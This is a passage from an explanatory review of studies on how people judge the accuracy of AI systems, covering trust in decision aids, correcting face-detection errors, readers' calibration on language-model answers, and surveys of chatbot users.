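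After every picture, people learned the true answer and whether their own decision had been correct. Every ten pictures, they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system." Trust stayed about the same throughout in both groups, and was higher among people whose aid had started at 100%. The earlier experiments in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) used a similar colour task without feedback. Holland and Neyedli report that trust fell in both groups there, and conclude that feedback keeps trust steady but doesn't make it accurate.

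The result doesn't contradict the ship experiments, because nobody in this study estimated the aid's accuracy. People may have noticed that the aid was getting worse and still marked the same point on the line, since the statement doesn't specify how accurate an aid must be to deserve trust. The feedback was also about the person's own decision, so to work out whether the aid had been right, they had to remember its recommendation and compare it with the true answer. Students in the ship experiments saw the aid's answer beside the correct one and had to estimate the aid's accuracy every time.

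The reported test also seems to treat each person's scores from different blocks as if they came from different people. That would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is, and it could hide changes within each person.

People were right more often when the aid was more accurate, and this link was stronger in the group whose aid started at 100%. Most people can hardly see the answer themselves when the split is 51 to 49, so they must have kept accepting much of the aid's advice. Those who started with a perfect aid were probably still accepting its advice when it was right only half the time.

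## When people correct the model's mistakes themselves

Many programs let people fix a model's mistakes. A user can drag a message out of the spam folder, or delete a face-detection box that a photo app drew around a lamp. Developers want this corrective feedback because they can train the next version on it. But people spend more time on a mistake when they have to fix it, and this could change how accurate they think the model is.

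### Redrawing boxes around faces

In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues had 153 people review three rounds of photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some boxes were around other objects, and some faces had no box. One group only marked each result as right or wrong. The other group also deleted the wrong boxes and drew the missing ones. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from round to round for some people, fell for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

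People who made corrections gave lower accuracy estimates, F(1,147) = 6.99, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They also trusted the system less. The paper plots the average estimates but doesn't report the difference in points. The effect size implies a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points, as in one of the groups that judged labels for jackets and laptops, that is about 5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 9.

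The gap did not clearly depend on whether the system got better or worse. A larger study also found that the direction of change made little difference to people who made corrections. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) had 713 people move misplaced boxes onto blurred faces. In one experiment, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed the same. Average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7, respectively. Everyone in this study made corrections, so it can't show how correcting affects people's estimates, and the ratings combine accuracy with trust.

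One possible reason for the 2020 gap is that people who redraw boxes look harder and notice more mistakes. The study's screening still allowed people to miss up to a quarter of them. If a system is 80% accurate, someone who notices every mistake would estimate 80%, and someone who misses a quarter of them would estimate 85%, a 5-point gap even if both remember accurately what they saw. But this would not explain why the people who made corrections underestimated the system. Some of them may have counted boxes instead of photographs, since a photograph with two missed faces is one mistake but needs two new boxes.

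The two groups also had different instructions. The people who made corrections believed the system would learn from them, while the others believed their answers were only for quality control, so the 2020 experiment could not separate the effect of correcting from the effect of this belief.

### Correcting without believing that the system learns

The first experiment in the 2026 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues was designed to separate them. It used the same face-detection task, now with an accuracy of 80% in every round. Some people only marked results as right or wrong, and others also corrected the boxes. Half of each group were told that the system would update itself between rounds and had to wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so, although it never changed.

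The 107 participants' estimates of accuracy did not clearly depend on whether they had been told about the updates, F(1,103) = 0.17. This counts against the idea that people give a system lower estimates because it fails to learn from them. But many of those told about the updates may not have been convinced that the system was learning from them. Their average rating for the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" was 4.7 out of 7. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about four in ten of these participants were neutral or disagreed.

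The effect of correcting mistakes is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback on objective mistakes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". That describes the 2020 experiment better than this one, in which accuracy never improved. In the results section, they report that correcting had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, with F(1,103) = 3.71 and p = .050, though that F value gives a p-value of about .057. Trust did not differ significantly either.

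Correcting had a significant effect only on a different question, which asked people at the end how much the system had changed. Those who had made corrections thought it had changed more for the worse, F(1,103) = 3.95. The threshold for significance is about 3.93, so this result was barely significant, and the result for perceived accuracy fell just short. The rating is weak evidence that people who made corrections saw the system getting worse, because their round-by-round estimates did not fall significantly faster than other people's.

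By the same rough conversion as before, the gap was about 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 9, which is close to the 2020 result. An experiment with 107 people has only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in 2020, so this result doesn't show that the effect had disappeared.

However, the two results are similar partly because the researchers reused data. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment: the people who made corrections and expected updates, and the people who did neither. If the groups in 2020 were equal in size, about 51 of the 107 participants had already contributed to the earlier result, so the new experiment is not an independent replication. Comparing only the two new groups would be closer to an independent test, although those groups also differed in what they believed about updates.

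### Estimates that drift while accuracy stays the same

Perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds of the face task, whether or not people made corrections, even though the system was right 80% of the time in every round. Recency can't explain the decline, because the latest round was no worse than the earlier ones.

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper found the opposite. Participants read short textbook passages that a classifier had labelled as history or computer science, and saw the five words that had contributed most to each label. One group gave the system no feedback. Another corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third also edited the list of words. The last two groups believed that the system was learning from them.

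The type of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy in either experiment (p = .39 and .42), but estimates rose over the rounds in every group. The first text experiment used the same order of passages for everyone, so estimates might have risen only because the later passages made the classifier look better. However, estimates also rose in the second text experiment, which rotated the order.

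The table compares the three experiments. The last row is a rough conversion from the published effect sizes, assuming a steady change and a standard deviation of 13 points.

| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, rotated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 students |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Mistakes per round | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average time for the whole study | 11 minutes | 19 minutes | 24 minutes |
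| Change in estimates from round 1 to round 3 | −5 points | +14 points | +7 points |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the fixed order did not cause the rise. But the rise was about half as large when the order rotated, so the fixed order may have caused part of it, though not all. The rise could instead have been smaller because the participants were now students rather than crowd workers.

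The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes make people lose faith in the face detector over time, while people who see the classifier's words gradually come to accept its reasoning. A simpler possibility is that people started with different expectations and learned from what they saw. Those who expected a nearly perfect face detector would lower their estimates as the mistakes added up, and those who expected little of a text classifier would raise theirs, so both groups would move toward the true figure of 80%. The statistical tests compare the rounds only with each other, so they don't show whether the estimates became more or less accurate.

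The wording of the question may also matter. After each round of photographs, people estimated how accurate the system had been in that round, but after each round of text, they estimated how likely it was to classify a passage correctly. Hopes about the system's future performance could more easily influence answers to the second question.

Many people expect a model to improve even if they give it no feedback. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to review a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Sixty people reviewed a fairly weak model without giving it feedback, and 47% of them expected it to do better on the next set of emails. One thought it would learn from its mistakes. If people in the text experiments thought the same way, their estimates could have risen in every group.

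Tiredness is a less likely cause of the drift. In University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026), people checked a model's descriptions of short videos, and those who had to write detailed corrections grew tired and performed worse over time. But in the face task, estimates also fell among people who only marked results as right or wrong. In the text experiments, which took about twice as long, estimates rose.

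### Are objective mistakes easier to remember?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the effect of correcting mistakes to memory. People who spend time fixing a mistake remember it better, and then give it too much weight when they estimate the model's accuracy. In face detection, a face is either in the box or it isn't, so every correction reminds people that the system was wrong. But choosing the five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers suggest that people who edit such a list feel they are teaching the system to think as they do, and don't hold the edits against it.

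This is plausible, but the difference it is meant to explain is not well established. In the 2026 data, correcting had no significant effect on perceived accuracy in either task. The text experiments were too small to rule out an effect like the one in 2020. If editing the words had lowered estimates by 0.4 standard deviations, there would be about a one in three chance that neither experiment would show a significant effect. The researchers also didn't compare the effects in the two tasks directly, which they would have to do to show that the tasks differ.

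The memory explanation might also predict both results without any role for subjectivity. In the face task, people do extra work only on the mistakes, because a photograph the model got right needs no new box. In the text task, people could edit the words for any passage, including the 12 out of 15 that the classifier got right, so the extra time would not make the mistakes more memorable than the successes.

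People in the text experiments also corrected objective mistakes. Each passage had one right answer, and two of the three groups corrected the label when it was wrong. Those groups didn't give lower accuracy estimates than the group that gave no feedback, which suggests that correcting an objective mistake isn't enough to lower perceived accuracy. The important difference may be effort, since choosing the other of two labels is quicker than drawing a box.

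The tasks also differed in other ways. The text task had half as many items and mistakes, and it showed people some of the reasons for each prediction. The researchers had also altered three words, including "hardware", so that the classifier associated them with history. A participant who noticed this could understand some of the mistakes. It is harder to understand a mistake in the image task, such as a box around a lamp. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly and that the explanations may have contributed.

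The hockey and baseball study provides the best evidence against their explanation that subjective feedback protects a model's reputation. Smith-Renner and colleagues compared people who gave no feedback, people who corrected or confirmed each label, and people who named the three words they thought most useful for sorting each email. In the experiment with the weaker model, 178 people saw it sort 15 of 20 emails correctly. Those who named words, the more subjective kind of feedback, rated its accuracy lower than those who gave no feedback. Those who corrected or confirmed labels did not clearly differ from either group.

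The comparison isn't perfect, because people here judged accuracy by rating, from 1 to 7, whether the model could tell the two kinds of email apart. In a second experiment, the model got 18 of the 20 emails right, which left people little reason to lower their ratings, and neither kind of feedback had a clear effect.

People who gave feedback to the weaker model also trusted it more, even though those who chose words thought it less accurate. These answers are compatible because the accuracy statement was about what the model could do now, while the trust statement was about whether it would sort the boss's emails correctly. Participants believed that the model would learn from their feedback before it sorted more emails. That belief would have been reasonable, since when the researchers later applied the feedback, the model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 86.2% with the chosen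 words and 83.6% with the corrected labels.

People who want to know a model's accuracy can avoid the problem by counting their corrections. Someone who has corrected the model on 6 of 30 photographs has judged 80% of its predictions to be right, and the program could display that figure. This works only if people check every prediction. In everyday use, feedback is usually optional, and nobody knows how many mistakes went uncorrected. Honeycutt and colleagues required feedback on every item, so their results may not apply to people who correct a model only when a mistake bothers them.

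### An experiment that would decide

To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary the kind of correction within a single task. All participants could see the same 90 photographs, each with a label and a box around the part that the model supposedly relied on. They would mark each label as right or wrong and, after each round, estimate what share of the labels had been correct. The model would be right 80% of the time throughout, making 18 mistakes in total.

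One group would do nothing more. The others would have extra work on 18 of the photographs:

- One group would choose the right label for each of the 18 mistakes, from a list long enough to take some time.
- Another would redraw the box on the same 18 mistakes to show the most relevant part of the picture, which is a matter of opinion.
- A third would redraw the box on 18 photographs that the model had labelled correctly.

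If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, only the people who choose new labels should give lower estimates. If time spent on mistakes lowers estimates, the people who redraw boxes on mistakes should give lower estimates too, but those who redraw boxes on correct predictions should not. If extra work lowers estimates by annoying people, all three groups should give lower estimates. Choosing labels and redrawing boxes would have to take about equally long, or effort could still explain a difference between the groups.

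The researchers should also test memory, which none of these studies did. At the end, participants could look at a mixture of photographs and say which ones the model had got wrong. If memory is the cause, the groups with lower estimates should also recognise more of the mistakes. With about 100 people per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups.

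## Estimating the accuracy of language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes its answers instead of choosing from a short list of labels, which makes its accuracy harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a picture labelled "horse" shows a horse, but people often ask a language model a question because they don't know the answer. The model also gives reasons in fluent prose, which can sound equally sure whether the answer is right or wrong.

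A single percentage also describes a language model less well than it describes an image classifier, because people use the same language model for many different tasks. Suppose a model answers 95% of news questions and 60% of arithmetic questions correctly. Its accuracy is 91.5% for someone who asks nine news questions for every arithmetic question, but 77.5% for someone who asks equal numbers of each.

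### What readers believe about answers they can't check

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge the accuracy of individual answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

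The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which the readers never saw. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They measured the errors in people's estimates with the expected calibration error. They sorted the estimates into bands, took the gap between the average estimate and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. For example, if the estimates in one band average 85% and only 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 25 points.

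They also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chosen questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
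| Calibration error: readers | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| AUC: model's confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| AUC: readers | 59% | 60% | 59% |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error came from overestimation. The average overestimate can't be larger than the calibration error, so it was at most 26 points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2, and probably close to those limits.

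Readers had little knowledge of their own to help them judge the model's answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence evenly, so answers the model was unsure of were much more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Readers' estimates of its accuracy can't have averaged more than about 80%. If they had given the same estimates for the full sample, they would have underestimated it, although they might have given higher estimates for easier questions.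 UC Irvine (2025) announced that the study showed people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. That claim is too broad, because the experiment shows overestimation only for sets of questions that the model gets right about half to two thirds of the time.

### Longer answers and words of doubt

In a second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other people explanations that varied in wording and length. The explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and others gave only the answer and the statement of certainty (about nine words).

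Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more certain, which is reasonable if the wording reflects accuracy. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, but the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who lowered their estimate after that explanation may have reacted to the bad physics as well as to the words "not completely sure".

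The researchers then tested what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. When GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or less, they kept only the estimates people had made after reading a low-certainty explanation. They kept only those made after a medium-certainty explanation when its confidence was between 65% and 75%, and only those made after a high-certainty explanation when it was above 75%. They used different cut-offs for the other models.

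| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' calibration error, original explanations | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| Readers' calibration error, matched wording | 15 points | 23 points | 11 points |
| Readers' AUC, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

The result is promising, but nobody in the study read a whole set of matched answers. The researchers also chose the best cut-offs using the same data they tested them on, which makes the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 20 points, still lower than 26. People might do even better after using a model with reliable wording for weeks, because they could learn what "somewhat sure" means.

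Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Readers could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know which answer was right.

Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as accurate as that confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent models are overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, so wording based on their confidence would pass the same errors on to readers. A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, but loses more than half of its correct answers.

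A chatbot's tone is currently a poor guide to its accuracy. Tow Center research described in Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots can sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right.

### From one answer to the next question

People also use the answers they have seen from a model to judge it and to decide what else to ask it. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this reasoning, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to law. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could change their estimate.

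Someone who sees a correct answer may reason as follows:

1. The model answered this question correctly, so it has the ability that the question requires.
2. The next question requires the same ability, or less of it.
3. The model will therefore probably answer the next question correctly too.

The second step usually works for people, but it can fail for a language model. Llama 2 70B calculated a quantity in an economics problem correctly, and people who saw this became more confident that it could work out

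((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)).

A person who can do the economics can probably do this sum, but the model got it wrong. The correct answer is −3. The model also correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

Most pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people expect of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's estimates and used those more often, so the collection overstates how often people generalise. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. The program predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

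A more capable model can be less accurate in use if people generalise wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each, it will be right 67% of the time. The first model will be right every time if people use it only for arithmetic, even though it can do less.

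The researchers argue that this happens with real models when mistakes are costly. They used their program's predictions in place of people's beliefs, and scored each belief b (the estimated chance of success) by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A higher α gives more weight to wrong answers. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when α was 1, but the worst when α was 99, which represents someone who will use a model only if they are at least 99% sure of it.

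The evidence for this reversal is weak. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on beliefs about questions the model gets wrong. The scores were 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, so the predicted beliefs about those questions differed by only one or two percentage points. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a difference that small could be due to chance. More importantly, the program predicted beliefs of around 60% for questions the models got wrong, regardless of the model.

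Two other studies suggest that people find it hard to learn a model's strengths and weaknesses. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in machine learning and language processing predicted models' scores from written descriptions of the tests. Their predictions missed by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score every time.

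### Expecting hard problems to be hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied one assumption behind these mistakes, that problems people find hard are also hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, and did about as well on problems that most people get wrong as on problems that nearly everyone gets right.

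Next, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right, but people gave about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overrated ChatGPT by roughly ten points on easy problems and underrated it by roughly 15 on hard ones, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

The same assumption affects what people learn from a mistake. Suppose a strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. A teacher who doesn't know which pupil wrote a test starts with even odds, and so expects a 40% chance of success on a hard problem. The teacher then sees one result:

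| Result seen | Chance that it is the strong pupil | Expected success on the next hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an easy problem | 5% | 22% |
| Failed a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Solved an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Solved a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

This reasoning is sound for pupils but not for ChatGPT, which failed easy and hard problems equally often. People could therefore learn no more from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one. ChatGPT solved about 80% of difficult problems, so someone who saw it get a primary-school problem wrong and concluded that it would be hopeless at difficult ones would have been mistaken.

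People did reason about ChatGPT in this way when they revised their estimate of its accuracy on a hard problem after seeing one result. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

Experience didn't fully correct the assumption. In another experiment, 117 people gave each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned whether their choice had solved it. The humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People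 saw results only for the option they picked, which made it harder to compare the two.

The researchers also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were misunderstandings that a person might make and others were stranger, but other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. In their example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is less strange than one about baby food. The strange mistakes lowered people's opinion of Dewey's performance 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 49% of the rest.

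Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction because most of Dewey's answers are good. They are right unless chatbots that make strange mistakes are also less accurate overall, in which case the parents were being sensible.

Anthis and colleagues, however, found no clear sign of the effect in their bidding experiment with diagrams. They suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes if it is easy to learn, as they do with calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

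### Newer chatbots and what their users believe

The accuracy figures in these experiments are now out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news questions for 14 days. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 5% of the questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 about 14%. The study included GPT-4o mini, the newest model that Steyvers and colleagues tested, as an older model for comparison. It answered about 31% incorrectly, an estimate based on the chatbots' average accuracy with and without it.

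In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2026, reported by Healthcare Dive, 18% of users rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate for health information. This is much less favorable than the estimates people gave for single answers. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because someone who thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time might not call it "very accurate" about medicine.

Other users seem to miss the mistakes. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users say they have never seen AI make something up. If a chatbot made one mistake in every 22 questions, the chance of getting 100 correct answers in a row would be about 1%. Everyday questions may be easier than news questions, and not every mistake is an invention, but many of these people have probably received false answers without noticing. Neither survey compares users'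 opinions with the measured accuracy of the chatbots they use.

Familiarity with a subject may be less help in spotting a model's mistakes than people think. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One judged by whether the phrasing seemed odd. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong, as did people who trusted chatbots more. Odd phrasing may also be a weaker clue now, since Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the remaining mistakes as polished and convincing.

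*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that readers rated genuine answers as more accurate than made-up ones. The study also varied how often the system refused to answer. Frequent refusals did not change how accurate people thought its answers were, even though a system that refuses when it is unsure should be right more often when it does answer.

The most direct comparison with a known accuracy comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which GPT-4.5 argued for answers that the researchers had assigned. In the first experiment, 123 students had five conversations with it and learned the correct answer after each. They then rated how often it had been wrong, from 1 to 7. If 1 means never and 7 means always, the ratings convert roughly to percentages:

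| Assistant in the first four conversations | Average rating | Rating as a share wrong | True share wrong over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 33% | about 10% |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 60% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 77% | about 90% |

Students' ratings were compressed toward the middle even when they could see every result. In later experiments without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, but a better model would presumably be at least as good at arguing for a false answer if someone told it to.

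### Does this conflict with underrating good classifiers?

People overrated language models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, but underrated accurate image classifiers in the experiments with plots. Both results can follow from the formula for missed mistakes and false alarms,

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d).

When people estimate the chance that each answer is right, d is their average doubt about wrong answers and f is their average doubt about right ones. Mistakes in a language model's answers are hard to see, as with the impossible sentences about jackets and laptops, so d is low. The table compares the person checking labels in the earlier example (d = 0.8, f = 0.1) with a reader who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones (d = 0.3, f = 0.2).

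| True accuracy | Estimate by the person checking labels | Estimate by the reader of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 79.5% |

The reader overrates any model that is less than 78% accurate and underrates any that is more accurate. For the three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, which were between 50% and 63% accurate, the overestimate would be 13 to 25 points, which is within the limits set by the calibration errors. The values of d and f are only illustrative, but they show that the results don't conflict. In the experiments, the language models had low accuracy on the chosen questions, and their mistakes were hard to see.

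If the reader's doubts stayed the same, a newer chatbot that is right 95% of the time would seem only 79.5% accurate, and the reader would still give each of its wrong answers a 70% chance of being right. But someone who has used a good chatbot for a year may doubt all of its answers less, including the wrong ones. Researchers could test this by showing people a random sample of a current chatbot's answers, instead of a sample chosen to include many doubtful ones, and asking how likely each is to be right.
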